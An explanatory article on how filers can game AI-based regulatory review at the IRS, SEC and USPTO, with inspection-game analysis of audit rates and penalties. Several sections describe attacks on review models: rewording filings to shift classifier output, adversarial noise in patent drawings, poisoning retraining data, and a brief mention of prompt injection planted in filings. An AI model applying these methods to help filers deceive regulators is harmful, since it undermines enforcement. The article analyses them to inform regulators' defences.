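# How regulated parties can manipulate AI-based regulatory review, and how regulators can defend it

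## What does an AI regulatory review system do?

In AI-based regulatory review, public agencies use statistical models and language models to choose which documents their staff should examine closely. Tax authorities apply such models to returns, securities regulators to disclosures, medicines regulators to applications and safety reports, and public health insurers to requests for payment. The person or firm that submits a document is the filer, and the model that scores, sorts or summarises it is the review model. An audit is the closer examination that may follow, usually by people, to establish the facts behind the filing. Filers write much of what a review model processes, so some of them can game the review, which means getting a better result by changing the document without changing their conduct.

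### The path of one tax return

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is the best-documented example, largely because two watchdogs keep inspecting it: the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Suppose a self-employed plumber files a Form 1040, the individual income tax return. It reaches the IRS as a set of amounts on numbered lines. If the plumber filed on paper, the agency first has to turn the page into data. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the IRS had at least six tools for extracting data from paper forms in June 2025, spread across five business units, and had retired two by August. Every later step uses the extracted data, so a digit misread at this stage carries through to the score.

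Next, the IRS gives the return a selection score, which helps it decide whether to audit the return. Since 1969, it has calculated this score with a formula called the Discriminant Index Function. The formula depends on audits from the National Research Program, which examines returns to get a statistically valid picture of compliance. A higher score means a more promising audit, and the IRS works through the returns from the highest score down. It also selects returns in other ways. Only about 29 percent of the field audits that the small-business division closed in fiscal 2023 began with this score, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025).

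A second model then suggests what the auditor should look at. Employees used to do this by hand, and the IRS told TIGTA that different employees reached different conclusions about the same returns. The model uses the relationships between lines across nearly all individual returns for the year. For each line that the plumber filled in, it computes an expected amount, *x̂*, and compares this with the reported amount, *x*. The line's risk score rises with the gap between them, |*x* − *x̂*|. If the plumber claims $40,000 in vehicle costs and the model's estimate, given everything else on the return, is $12,000, the $28,000 gap would push that line towards the top of the list. (The figures are invented; TIGTA published the principle and redacted much of the detail.) The IRS reruns the model about six times for each tax year as more returns come in.

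An examiner receives the return with the model's top three issues attached, and may drop any of them or add others. The examiner then asks for receipts and records. The IRS either adjusts the tax, with a penalty where the law provides for one, or closes the audit with no change. If there are adjustments, the examiner lists them by issue and amount on a standard form.

That form could start another round, because a model needs audit results to improve. In practice, the feedback is limited. For tax year 2021, the earliest audits began in October 2022 and the last model run took place in February 2023, so only audits that opened and closed within those few months could have informed it. Corporate cases are slower still, and those that the large-business division closed in fiscal 2023 had taken more than a year on average. TIGTA still recommended that the IRS feed results back into its models,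 for instance by dropping issues that repeatedly prove unproductive. The IRS agreed, subject to staffing, and the public register of TIGTA recommendations lists this one as open.

The 1969 formula is supervised, meaning that the IRS fits it to cases whose outcome it already knows. The line-by-line model is unsupervised. Its training data doesn't show which returns broke the rules, so it measures only how far a return departs from the pattern of other returns. This lets it adapt quickly to a new tax year, but its score reflects how unusual a return is rather than how dishonest. An honest plumber with an unusual year gets a high risk score, and if most plumbers overstated their vehicle costs by a similar amount, the model would treat the overstated figure as normal.

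### Numbers, labels and prose

A scoring model takes a fixed set of fields and returns a number, so it suits forms filled with numbers. But much of what regulators receive is prose, for which agencies use two other kinds of model.

A text classifier assigns a passage a label from a fixed list, usually with a probability. It might sort complaints by subject or flag a paragraph for a second look. It can also route scanned letters to the right office. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* reports that the Treasury inventory released in January 2026 included an IRS tool for routing letters that was not yet in service.

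A language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, takes text of almost any length and produces new text, such as a summary, an answer to a question, or a draft letter. PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* (2026) describes revenue agents using one to write first drafts of audit reports and document requests, which the agents then revise.

An agency can find errors in scores and labels more easily than errors in summaries. It can compare thousands of scores or labels with what auditors later found and count the errors. A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the one paragraph that mattered, and nobody will notice the omission without reading the original, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

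### Misses, false alarms and scarce auditors

A review model can make two kinds of error. It can clear a filing that breaks the rules, which is called a miss or false negative, or it can flag a filing that follows them, which is called a false alarm.

An example with invented numbers shows how these errors interact with a limited staff. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 filings break the rules, and a model flags 80 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other filings. That gives 4,000 correct flags and 9,500 false alarms, so fewer than a third of the flagged filings contain a violation, even though the model is fairly good. If the agency can carry out 1,000 audits, choosing filings at random would uncover about 50 violations, while choosing at random from the flagged filings would uncover nearly 300. That is a sixfold improvement, but some 4,700 violations would remain undiscovered.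 The model would have missed 1,000 of these and flagged the other 3,700 or so, which the agency would not have the staff to audit.

The effective threshold for an audit depends on the number of auditors as well as on the evidence in the filing. If the agency can audit a thousand filings and picks them strictly in order of score, a filer can escape by ranking below the thousandth most suspicious filing, even if its own filing still looks suspicious.

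Real audit capacity is often much tighter than in this example. The IRS audited 0.1 percent of large, complex partnerships for tax year 2019. It planned to raise that to 1 percent for 2026, but TIGTA thought this was unlikely because of the government's cost cutting. According to TIGTA, the IRS identified 1,617 potential large partnerships for tax year 2021 and used a machine-learning model to search their returns for outliers, such as expenses that were high compared with those of other filers. Staff reviewed 150 returns. The IRS then audited 82 partnerships with average assets above $10 billion, including three from outside the 150. About 95 percent of the 1,617 were therefore not audited through this process.

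The IRS's main measure of false alarms is the no-change rate, the share of audits that end without any change to the return. In audits closed between fiscal 2015 and 2018, nearly half of the corporate returns selected by an older scoring model produced no change. The rate is a rough measure because an auditor may miss a real violation, for example in a partnership with several tiers of other partnerships beneath it. Audits that find nothing also tend to close sooner, so the rate for recent years is higher at first than it will be once the longer audits finish.

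An agency may accept a higher no-change rate if it recovers more tax. The IRS piloted a new model for selecting individual returns and found that it would bring in more tax per hour of audit work but also produce more audits with no change. A few large recoveries can make up for many audits that find nothing, but the honest taxpayers who are audited bear part of the burden. At the time of TIGTA's report, the IRS had not decided whether to deploy the model.

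The no-change rate also does not measure how many violations the model misses, because it covers only audited returns. This gap is more serious than the roughness of the measure, because a model that missed a whole category of violation could still have an excellent no-change rate. To estimate misses, an agency has to examine filings that the model would have cleared. One way is to audit filings at random, regardless of their selection scores. The IRS has also begun to review a sample of the partnership returns in which its model found no risk. The sums at stake are large. The IRS estimates that Americans did not pay $688 billion of the tax they owed for 2021 on time, including $542 billion that was due to underreporting.

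### How much of this is in use

Press accounts credit the IRS with 61, 126 or 129 uses of AI, but the figures refer to different things. GAO counted 126 active entries in the agency's internal inventory in June 2025, up from 10 in the first public list of August 2022. Of the 126, 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research projects, which left 61 that the IRS could have made public. FedScoop also counted 61 IRS uses in the January 2026 Treasury inventory (National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* puts the number at 60), but that is a different list, and GAO found only 25 of its own 61 there. The 129 is the total for the whole Treasury Department, which FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says* later gave as the figure for the IRS alone.

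The IRS inventory had grown to 225 uses by December 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*. Some of that growth may not be new technology, since GAO found that the IRS had often listed tools a year or more after starting work on them.

Press reports have also misstated the spending figure. The IRS estimated that AI cost its IT division and its research and analytics office a combined total of over $58 million in fiscal 2024. FedScoop attributed the whole sum to the research office, and PYMNTS reported it as fiscal 2025 spending. The research office estimated its own AI costs at over $28 million for 2025 and $32 million for 2026. All of these estimates leave out some staff costs, which the IRS thinks could add more than 30 percent.

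Most of the uses in these totals are not relevant to gaming, such as chatbots, meeting summaries and tools for rewriting old computer code. GAO found 43 uses aimed at tax compliance and fraud, of which 18 were operating in June 2025. Another operating tool also ranks work by priority, though the IRS files it under efficiency. The trend is still upward. In October 2026 the head of the IRS was pushing for an "AI-first IRS", according to Heckman's *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (2026).

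Fifty-six federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, about double the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Here too, only a fraction involve reviewing filings, but the examples cover several kinds of regulator. In June 2025 the Food and Drug Administration launched Elsa, a language model that advises staff by summarising reports of side effects, comparing drug labels and helping to identify sites for inspection. Staff still make the decisions. In October 2025 the Patent and Trademark Office announced a pilot in which an automated search sends the applicant a ranked list of earlier documents before an examiner takes up the case. The examiner still decides whether to grant the patent. Medicare's WISeR programme, announced in 2025 for six states, has contractors use AI to screen requests for certain treatments, but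 a licensed clinician must make any final refusal. The Securities and Exchange Commission has for years used models that analyse the text of investment advisers' filings to help choose which advisers to examine.

### Advising and deciding

Agencies usually describe their review models as advisory, which is mostly accurate for the IRS. In most of the compliance and fraud uses that GAO reviewed, the model produces a score or recommendation and an official decides whether to open an audit or investigation. For medium-sized corporations, the IRS does not show the model's scores to the employees who judge whether a return deserves an audit, so a high score cannot sway them directly.

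GAO found two exceptions, both concerning identity theft. One tool decides whether to grant relief to taxpayers whose accounts the IRS had marked as at risk. The other pauses a refund when it looks like an identity thief filed the return, and an employee then decides whether to release the money. Both tools act before anyone has looked at the case.

The distinction applies only to filings that reach a person. Suppose the plumber's return gets a low selection score and there is no other reason to audit it. No examiner opens it, so the return stands as filed and the model's score decides the outcome. An agency can truthfully report that a human approves every audit even though its model settles most cases by not selecting them for review. A filer with something to hide gains most from this outcome, which can happen without any official making a mistake.

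Regulatory review differs from most forecasting problems because someone profits when the forecast is wrong. Employers report wages and banks report interest, so the agency can compare those parts of a return with third-party data. For much of the rest, including the plumber's vehicle costs, the agency has only the filer's own figures until an auditor asks for receipts. The filer chooses those figures, writes the explanation, decides what to leave out, and keeps the money if the model misses a violation.

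## How can a filer who understands the model influence its result?

A filer who knows what a review model looks for can respond in several ways, and only some of them break the rules. Take four self-employed plumbers, Anna, Ben, Carla and David, who all believe that the tax agency looks closely at vehicle costs above $15,000. Each of them reports $14,900. (The people and the figures are invented.)

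Anna had been claiming some private trips by mistake. She starts a mileage log and claims only her business trips, which come to $14,900. This is real improvement. Ben has $19,000 in genuine costs, and the instructions let him enter some of them on either of two lines, so he moves $4,100 to the other line. This is lawful presentation and doesn't change his tax. Carla drives until her costs approach $15,000, then pays a courier to collect her parts. She has changed her conduct to stay just under a threshold, which is legal but makes her no more compliant. David spent $5,000 on business driving but claims $14,900 because he thinks that figure will pass. This is falsehood. If he hid income, that would be concealment.

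Ben, Carla and David have all gamed the model, since none of them has improved the conduct the agency cares about. Only David has broken the law. Ben may even have saved the agency some work, because an audit of his vehicle costs would have found nothing wrong. In *Government by Algorithm*, a study of AI in US federal agencies, Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020) also accept that some gaming is harmless or even useful, though they think it often makes a model less accurate.

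If the four returns are otherwise alike, the model cannot tell them apart. It receives the same amount for each plumber, *x* = $14,900, and computes the same expected amount, say *x̂* = $12,000, so each has a gap of $2,900. More generally, a selection score is a function *s*(*x*) of the model's input, so two filers with the same *x* get the same score whatever they did. A more powerful model would not help, because the difference between Anna and David is in her mileage log and his missing receipts, which are not part of the input. Real returns are seldom identical, and David's fuel bill might look odd beside his income, but if he understands the model, he will try to remove such traces.

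### Reported figures

David needs only a rough idea of what similar plumbers report, not the agency's formula. But staying close to their figures costs him money. If he had hoped to claim $40,000, reporting $14,900 cuts his false deduction from $35,000 to $9,900. The model therefore limits the size of a violation even when it fails to detect it.

The filer also has to keep his figures consistent with each other, because the IRS model uses the relationships between lines. Companies have more of these relationships to keep consistent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) compares some 200 metrics in the financial reports of more than 7,000 companies, according to Engstrom and colleagues, so a company that adjusts one figure may make another look strange. A filer can do very little to manipulate figures that the agency can check against third-party data.

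### Wording

The best-known example of influence through wording is a prediction about the Form ADV Fraud Predictor, a tool the SEC built to help choose which investment advisers to investigate. Advisers above a certain size file a Form ADV with the SEC each year, describing their business, fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary history. According to Engstrom and colleagues, the tool first converts each form into plain text. A topic model then finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes each form as a mixture of these topics. Finally, a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, uses the topics and other information to mark each adviser as high, medium or low priority. The SEC trained the random forest on advisers whom its staff had earlier referred for enforcement.

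An adviser who changed the form's vocabulary would change its mixture of topics, and perhaps its priority. Engstrom and colleagues warn that an adviser who knew how the tool worked could include or leave out key language to foil it, but they cite no adviser who did.

The adviser would have to know which topics raise the priority. The adviser could look for patterns in past filings, which the SEC publishes in bulk as *Form ADV Data*, but the filings alone do not show which advisers the staff referred for enforcement. The tool also uses information from interviews and site visits, which the adviser cannot change by rewording the form. Rewriting a few paragraphs takes little effort, but a vague account of a conflict of interest may itself break the disclosure rules.

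The absence of a documented case of manipulation is weak evidence that nobody has tried it. SEC technologists and enforcement staff in one regional office checked how often an examination confirmed a problem that the tool had flagged, but that check provides little information about advisers the tool had not flagged. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose that agencies set aside a random group of cases for people to decide without the model, which would give agencies a better chance of noticing manipulation.

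It is unclear whether the SEC still uses the tool. The SEC's (2024) overview of its AI work, last reviewed or updated in October 2026, does not mention it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* doesn't either, but that briefing gives only four examples of the 60 internal uses the SEC reported for 2025. The risk remains even if the SEC has stopped using this tool, because wording can affect the output of any model that processes prose, and a language model may even follow instructions planted in the text (prompt injection).

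### Category and office

Filers can also influence who reviews their filings. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) assigns every application subject codes from a scheme with more than 250,000 entries. The codes help determine which unit examines the application, and some units grant patents more readily than others. Engstrom and colleagues write that applicants have long adjusted their applications to reach a more generous unit, but they give no figure for how often this works.

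Their prediction is about automated code assignment. In 2020 a contractor appeared to be assigning the codes with a machine-learning model and human experts, based on the description, claims and drawings in each application. An applicant could try to mislead the model directly, for instance by adding random noise to the drawings, since researchers have fooled leading image classifiers this way.

To steer an application, the applicant has to know which units are generous, which codes lead to them and what content attracts those codes. The claims set the legal limits of what a patent protects, so claims written for the classifier may protect less than the inventor wanted. Applicants also owe the office candour and good faith, and if they breach that duty they can lose the whole patent in later litigation. Engstrom and colleagues doubt that the existing rules cover wording chosen to fool a model,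 and suggest that the office say explicitly that they do.

According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Needs to Improve Oversight and Implementation of Patent Classification* (2023), the two contractors that classified incoming applications had average error rates of 19 and 27 percent between March 2021 and December 2022, above the 10 percent their contracts allowed. With so many errors, an applicant trying to steer an application can't be sure where it will go. The errors also make steering harder to spot, because a deliberate misclassification looks much like an accidental one.

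In October 2020 the office began routing applications with an algorithm that matched their codes to each examiner's past work. Some examiners complained that they were getting applications they were not qualified to examine, and in August 2022 the office paused the change and returned to an older set of codes. A year later it had no date for trying again. An examiner who disagrees with an application's codes can challenge them, and a supervisor decides. Such challenges may catch obvious attempts to steer an application, but an examiner has little reason to challenge a plausible code that also suits the applicant.

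In June 2025, Holcombe, Vidovich and colleagues (2025) still listed automatic classification among the office's current tools in *USPTO Hour Artificial Intelligence*. They do not say whether algorithmic routing has resumed, or whether the classifier is the contractor's model from 2020. They also describe a more direct form of influence, in which applicants assign document codes to their own submissions. A new tool, which the office expected to review about 18 million documents a year, checks those codes and sometimes suggests different ones.

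A steered patent application still goes to an examiner, unlike a tax return with a low selection score, so the applicant influences only which examiner reviews it.

### What the filing leaves out

Leaving something out takes the least technical knowledge. A model can only score what it receives, so the filer mainly needs to know whether the agency could learn the missing fact from someone else. An omission takes almost no effort, but it can hurt the filer later. Leaving out a fact that the law requires is itself a violation, and an auditor who finds the omission will probably look harder at everything else.

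A filer can get a similar effect without omitting anything. Engstrom and colleagues warn that a patent applicant could describe an invention completely, but in terms that keep the search system from finding the relevant earlier patents, so the examiner would not see the documents that count against it. They also note that applicants often cite far more earlier work than necessary, which slows examiners down. Examiners have about 19 hours per application on average, so they may not get to the one reference that matters in a long list.

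### The data that trains later models

A filing can also affect how the agency judges future filings, sometimes without anyone intending it. Suppose an adviser commits a new kind of fraud and the SEC's model gives the adviser a low priority. Staff don't investigate, so the adviser isn't among the known violators when the SEC next trains the model, and the new version is no better at recognising that kind of fraud. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to predictive policing, in which police use a model to decide which neighbourhoods to patrol, then train it on the arrests they make there, which leads them to send more officers there.

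Doing this on purpose is much harder. The filer would have to know which cases the agency uses for training and when it retrains, and then get enough misleading records into the data. One taxpayer among millions has almost no effect on what the IRS model treats as normal, but a few firms could have a large effect in an industry where the agency has only a few hundred past cases to train on. A firm that files regularly could also spread its changes over several reporting periods. As an extreme case, Engstrom and colleagues mention regulated parties gaining access to the tool itself and feeding it corrupt data, which would require a break-in or an insider and carry serious legal risks.

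### Where filers get their knowledge

Much of what a filer needs is public. Agencies publish their forms, instructions and classification schemes, though people disagree about how much more they should publish. Agencies also reveal information through their decisions. A patent examiner who rejects an application has to explain why and cite the earlier documents, so the applicant learns from each rejection. A taxpayer whose return goes unaudited learns much less, since the return may have had a low score or the agency may have run out of auditors. A law firm or tax preparer with thousands of clients can compare results across all of them.

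Former agency staff know things the agency doesn't publish, such as which issues examiners tend to drop as unproductive. This knowledge becomes less useful as the agency changes its models, though office habits may outlast several versions of the software.

Contractors can know even more, because some of them build the models. Engstrom and colleagues found that private companies supplied the AI for a third of the 157 federal uses they counted. They also found that the company behind the patent office's classification tool sold services to patent applicants and advertised its work for the office. They do not report that it passed on confidential details. The concern is that it had a commercial reason to do so, and that even honest employees would find it hard to forget what they knew about the classifier when advising clients on drafting applications.

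Federal purchasing rules require officials to identify such conflicts early and to avoid or reduce the serious ones. Contracts can also restrict what a company passes on. A USPTO contract clause dated October 2022 requires the contractor to keep government data in the strictest confidence. This should deter a contractor from handing over documents or data, but general know-how is harder to police. The USPTO has also had trouble enforcing simpler terms. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that in 2021 the USPTO had rated both classification contractors "very good" for quality while their error rates were well above the contractual limit. Engstrom and colleagues add that contractors can use trade-secret claims to keep the details of a tool from the public, and that such claims once left the Department of Homeland Security unable to explain the failure rates of its iris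 scanners. A contractor's private clients could therefore understand a tool better than the agency that relies on it.

A filer may not need inside information if the agency uses a commercial model that anyone can buy. It could test different drafts on its own copy and submit the one that does best. The Congressional Research Service notes that relatively few developers dominate the market for advanced AI models, which makes it more likely that an agency and the firms it regulates will use the same ones. The filer's tests would not match the agency's review exactly, because the filer would still lack the agency's instructions to the model, cut-offs and internal data.

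In June 2025, according to Holcombe and colleagues, the patent office asked companies to propose AI tools for searching earlier patents and drafting examiners' letters. It said it would keep the rights to any models, data and code developed in response, which would limit a vendor's freedom to resell the same work to applicants. It also asked for low-cost or free offers that might involve something other than money. A company that charges nothing will want some other benefit, such as a reputation for knowing how the office works, which is valuable to patent applicants.

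Most of these sources favour large filers. Studying a model costs about the same whether a firm uses the results once or a thousand times, so a large bank can justify hiring specialists while a two-person advisory firm can't. Engstrom and colleagues expect enforcement to fall more heavily on smaller firms as a result. The agency might then misread its records, because fewer flags on large firms could mean they follow the rules more closely or only that they have learned what the model flags.

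## When does gaming the review pay?

Regulated parties gain most from gaming the review before the regulator has adjusted to it. Economists study this adjustment with the inspection game, a model in which one side chooses whether to violate the rules and the other chooses whether to inspect. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists arms control, tax auditing, fare evasion and pollution among the model's uses.

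### The game in numbers

Suppose an undetected violation gains the filer 10. If the regulator detects it, the filer loses that gain and ends up 40 worse off than if it had complied. An audit costs the regulator 3, and catching a violation is worth 30 to it. For now, assume that an audit of a violation always detects it. (The payoffs are invented, and the unit could be thousands of dollars.)

Neither the regulator nor the filers can settle on a fixed choice. If the regulator audited every filing, every filer would comply and the audits would be wasted, so the regulator would stop. If it audited nobody, every filer would violate the rules and the regulator would start again. In the only stable outcome, called a Nash equilibrium, the regulator audits some filings and some filers violate the rules, at rates where neither side can gain by changing its own choice.

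Let *p* be the probability of an audit. A filer who complies gets 0. A filer who violates gets 10 if not audited and −40 if audited, which averages 10 − 50*p*. The two choices are equally good when *p* = 0.2. Now let *q* be the probability of a violation. An audit brings the regulator 30*q* on average and costs 3, so the regulator is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when *q* = 0.1.

In 100 filings, the regulator would audit 20, and 10 would contain violations. It would catch 2 of the violations and miss the other 8. Filers don't have to choose at random whether to violate, since *q* can be the share of filers who violate.

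### Raising the penalty

The audit rate depends on the filer's payoffs, and the violation rate depends on the regulator's, so a heavier penalty reduces audits but not violations. If the penalty rises from 40 to 90, a violation earns the filer 10 − 100*p* on average, and the audit rate falls by half, to 0.1. The regulator's payoffs haven't changed, so the violation rate stays at 0.1, and the regulator now catches only 1 violation in 10.

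Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, called it the Robinson Crusoe fallacy to treat an opponent who can respond to one's choices as if they were part of nature. Someone without an umbrella who stays at home because it may rain has no effect on the weather, but a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who can change their patrols in response.

Experiments give the argument mixed support. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the prediction in the laboratory and found evidence against it. People who think only a step or two ahead will react to a large penalty without considering whether inspectors will then inspect less. A bank with a team of specialists may well think further ahead than a laboratory volunteer, so the theory could fit large filers better than small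 ones.

Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, also found that fines reduced violations, but standard theory predicted this for their version of the game. In the theory, it matters who receives the fine as well as how much the filer pays. If the regulator keeps the fine, for instance, raising the penalty by 50 would also raise the value of a catch from 30 to 80, and violations would fall to 3/80, or just under 4 percent.

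### What gaming adds

Suppose filers find a way to halve the chance that an audit detects a violation. For example, a taxpayer might get through an audit without being caught by keeping a false line off the IRS model's list of top issues. The idea that inspected parties may falsify data is well established in this field, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) includes it in its models.

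When the first filer games the review, the regulator is still auditing 20 percent of filings, so the filer's chance of detection drops to 10 percent and the average payoff of a violation rises from 0 to 5. The filer therefore gains from any method that costs less than 5 per filing.

Then the regulator responds. Once every violator games, a violation averages 10 − 25*p*, so the audit rate has to reach 0.4 before filers are indifferent again. An audit catches a violation only half as often, so the regulator is indifferent when 15*q* = 3, which gives *q* = 0.2. Both rates have doubled. In general, with *g* for the filer's gain, *f* for the penalty, *c* for the cost of an audit, *v* for the value of a catch and *d* for the chance that an audit detects a violation:

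*p* = *g* / [*d*(*g* + *f*)] and *q* = *c* / (*d* × *v*)

Violators' average gain is back to 0, less whatever they spend on gaming. Everyone else is worse off. Undetected violations rise from 8 to 16 per 100 filings, and the regulator pays for 40 audits instead of 20. Audits of compliant filings rise from 18 to 32.

The no-change rate, the share of audits that find nothing, would not reveal any of this. At the start, 18 of 20 audits find nothing. After gaming spreads, 36 of 40 find nothing, 32 because the filer complied and 4 because the audit failed. The rate is 90 percent both times because, in equilibrium, the share of audits that catch something always equals the cost of an audit divided by the value of a catch.

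This assumes that the regulator can double its audits. If its staff can't audit more than 20 of every 100 filings, violating still yields 5 on average, and in this game a filer who knows the method has no reason to comply.

Automation can help by making audits cheaper, for instance by drafting document requests. If the cost of an audit falls from 3 to 1.5 while filers go on gaming, the violation rate returns to 0.1 and undetected violations return to 8. The audit rate stays at 0.4 because nothing has changed for the filers, so compliant filers each face twice as many audits as they did at the start. The saving is only useful if the cheaper audit works as well as the old one. Violations depend on *c*/*d*, so a tool that halves both the cost of an audit and its chance of success leaves the violation rate unchanged.

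### Binding the regulator in advance

Tullock (1995), in *Further Comments on Penalty and Crime*, objected that Tsebelis had to assume the police are unsupervised, when in fact they are supervised. The objection has force, because if a legislature raised the penalty to 90 and required the regulator to keep auditing 20 percent of filings, a violation would have an average payoff of −10 and nobody who understood the odds would commit one.

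Tullock's objection is in effect an argument for commitment, in which the regulator binds itself to an audit policy before filers act. In von Stengel's version, which extends Maschler's 1966 work, the regulator uses a random device, such as a roulette wheel, to decide whether to inspect, with a probability that filers can verify. The best audit rate is unchanged (20 percent in the starting case), but filers now comply because they gain nothing by violating at that rate and would lose if it were slightly higher.

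Suppose each undetected violation does 30 units of harm, and detecting a violation fully reverses its harm. Without commitment, the regulator's total loss on 100 filings is 300, with 60 from audits and 240 from the 8 violations it misses. With commitment, the loss is 60. If filers game the review, the loss is 600 without commitment and 120 with it, so commitment saves 480 instead of 240.

| Per 100 filings | Audits | Violations | Undetected violations | Audits of compliant filings |
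|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Penalty of 90 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Gaming halves detection | 40 | 20 | 16 | 32 |
| Gaming, with audit cost halved | 40 | 10 | 8 | 36 |
| Gaming, with commitment | just over 40 | 0 | 0 | just over 40 |

Such a promise is hard for a regulator to keep. Once everyone complies, every audit costs money and finds nothing, which gives budget officials a reason to cut audits. If the regulator quietly cuts back and filers find out, the violations return. The policy therefore needs a safeguard, such as a statute or a protected budget. Cost cutting has already put the IRS's plan to audit more large partnerships in doubt.

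Filers must also believe that the regulator has audits left. Suppose it has one audit for two filing periods, and the filer can see when it has been used. With the starting payoffs, under von Stengel's formula, the regulator uses the audit in the first period with a probability of only one in six. At that probability, the filer complies in the first period. If the regulator does use the audit then, the filer can violate in the second period without risk. A regulator that visibly uses up its audit budget early in the year gives filers the same opportunity on a larger scale.

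### Which filings to audit

So far we have treated all filings as alike. In practice, some false claims are worth more than others, so the regulator has to decide where to focus its audits.

Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, look for the audit policy that minimises the most anyone could gain by lying when everyone else is honest. They first consider decisions with a fixed cut-off, such as whether an applicant qualifies for a loan. They call a report suspicious if it passes but could have come from someone whose true answers would fail. The best policy audits all suspicious reports at the same rate, so with 100 audits and 500 suspicious reports, each has a 20 percent chance of being audited. It never audits reports that must be true and always audits any that must be false.

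An uneven audit policy makes some lies safer than others, and a liar will choose the safest. Working strictly down a ranked list is extremely uneven, because a filer just below the cutoff faces no audit. However, the uniform rule requires working out which reports are suspicious, which can be computationally intractable. When applicants compete for a fixed number of places, the rule is also only approximately optimal.

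*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) instead seeks to maximise the regulator's payoff even if filers respond in the way that hurts it most. Its example is Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets, where the agency can check only a fraction of claims. In the model, each filer's circumstances fall into one of several ordered bands. The filer reports a band, and reporting a higher one brings a larger payment. The regulator commits to an audit probability for each reported band. An audit always exposes a false report, and the penalty is at least as large as the payment.

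In one example, half the filers are in a low band and half in a high band. A filer gets 1 for claiming the low band and 2 for claiming the high band, the penalty for falsely claiming the high band is 4, and an audit costs 1. If the audit rate is *p*, a low-band filer gets 1 by telling the truth and 2 − 4*p* on average by lying, so the threshold is an audit rate of 25 percent. Below it, every low-band filer lies and the regulator's payoff is under 0.25. Just above it, everyone is honest and the payoff is nearly 1.875. At exactly 25 percent, low-band filers are indifferent, but the analysis assumes the worst case for the regulator, in which they all lie, so the payoff is 0.25. No policy is optimal, because the regulator can always do slightly better by lowering the audit rate closer to 25 percent while keeping it above that. The algorithm therefore returns a policy whose payoff is as close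 to 1.875 as the user asks for.

Even with many bands, filers in or above a certain band tell the truth, because their honest payment is larger than the average payoff from the best lie. Everyone below that band tells the most profitable lie. The algorithm tries every combination of the lowest honest band and the band that liars claim, works out suitable audit rates for each, and keeps the best result. With 200 bands, there are 40,000 combinations, which a computer can check quickly.

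Larger claims need to be audited more often. In one of their simulations, three bands pay 1, 2 and 3, with penalties of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. To make everyone honest, the regulator would have to audit about 29 percent of the middle claims, 44 percent of the top ones, and none of the lowest. If its budget covers no more than about 22 audits per 100 filers, no policy at these amounts can rule out every filer claiming the top band.

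Das and colleagues give a second algorithm for a regulator that doesn't know how many filers are in each band. It tries different policies over repeated rounds, and its average shortfall against the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero. They also let the regulator choose its audit rates after seeing the reports, but under their assumptions about penalties and about how filers respond, this doesn't help the regulator.

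They also prove that a heavier penalty or a cheaper audit never makes a regulator that uses the best policy worse off. This is consistent with Tsebelis's argument once the regulator can commit to a policy. When the penalty rises, a committed regulator can cut its audits in proportion, leave filers' behaviour unchanged, and save money. Unlike the regulator in the simple game, it can instead keep auditing at the same rate and get more compliance.

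When Das and colleagues adopt the earlier aim of minimising the gain from lying, and limit their model to a pass-or-fail decision, they get the same uniform audit rate as Estornell and colleagues. But the same policy can score very differently under the two aims. In the two-band example, an audit rate of 24 percent leaves a gain from lying of only 0.04, which seems close to success by the earlier measure. Yet every low-band filer lies, and the regulator gets 0.24 when it could have had nearly 1.875. Real people are unlikely to all lie for a gain of 0.04, so the sudden collapse depends heavily on the assumption that filers calculate perfectly. It is still a good reason to set audit rates with some margin.

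This model assumes that audits always catch a lie, so it doesn't cover the gaming described earlier. Das and colleagues leave imperfect verification as an open problem. In the two-band example, halving the chance that an audit catches a lie would double the threshold to 50 percent.

A regulator can also vary its checks within a single filing. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models a decision-maker who chooses both the scoring rule and a separate checking rate for each item an applicant could fake. In the paper's example, a loan applicant falls just short of approval. Earning a credential would cost 0.6, inflating income 0.3 and inflating self-reported assets 0.2, and the applicant loses 2 if the lender catches a fake. When the lender checks 5 percent of claims, the risk adds 0.1 to the cost of each fake, so inflating assets costs least. When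 it checks 40 percent under the same scoring rule, the risk adds 0.8, so the applicant earns the credential instead.

Finding the best allocation of checks can be very hard if applicants can combine fakes in overlapping ways and the number of checks is capped. The problem becomes tractable again if the decision-maker instead pays for each check.

### What fails outside the example

The worked example assumes that both sides know all the payoffs, that filers care only about their average payoff, and that auditors never accuse an honest filer.

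Filers differ in how much they could gain by violating, so a single audit rate deters only some of them. At a 20 percent rate, a filer who could gain 20 rather than 10 would average 8 from violating, and deterring that filer would take a rate of 33 percent. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that even the best uniform rate may leave some gaming, because stopping the last few filers would cost more than it is worth. Deterrence also depends on what filers know about the chance of an audit. Filers can look up the penalty in the law, but they usually have to guess the audit rate, and a filer who guesses 10 percent when the true rate is 20 will violate and often regret it.

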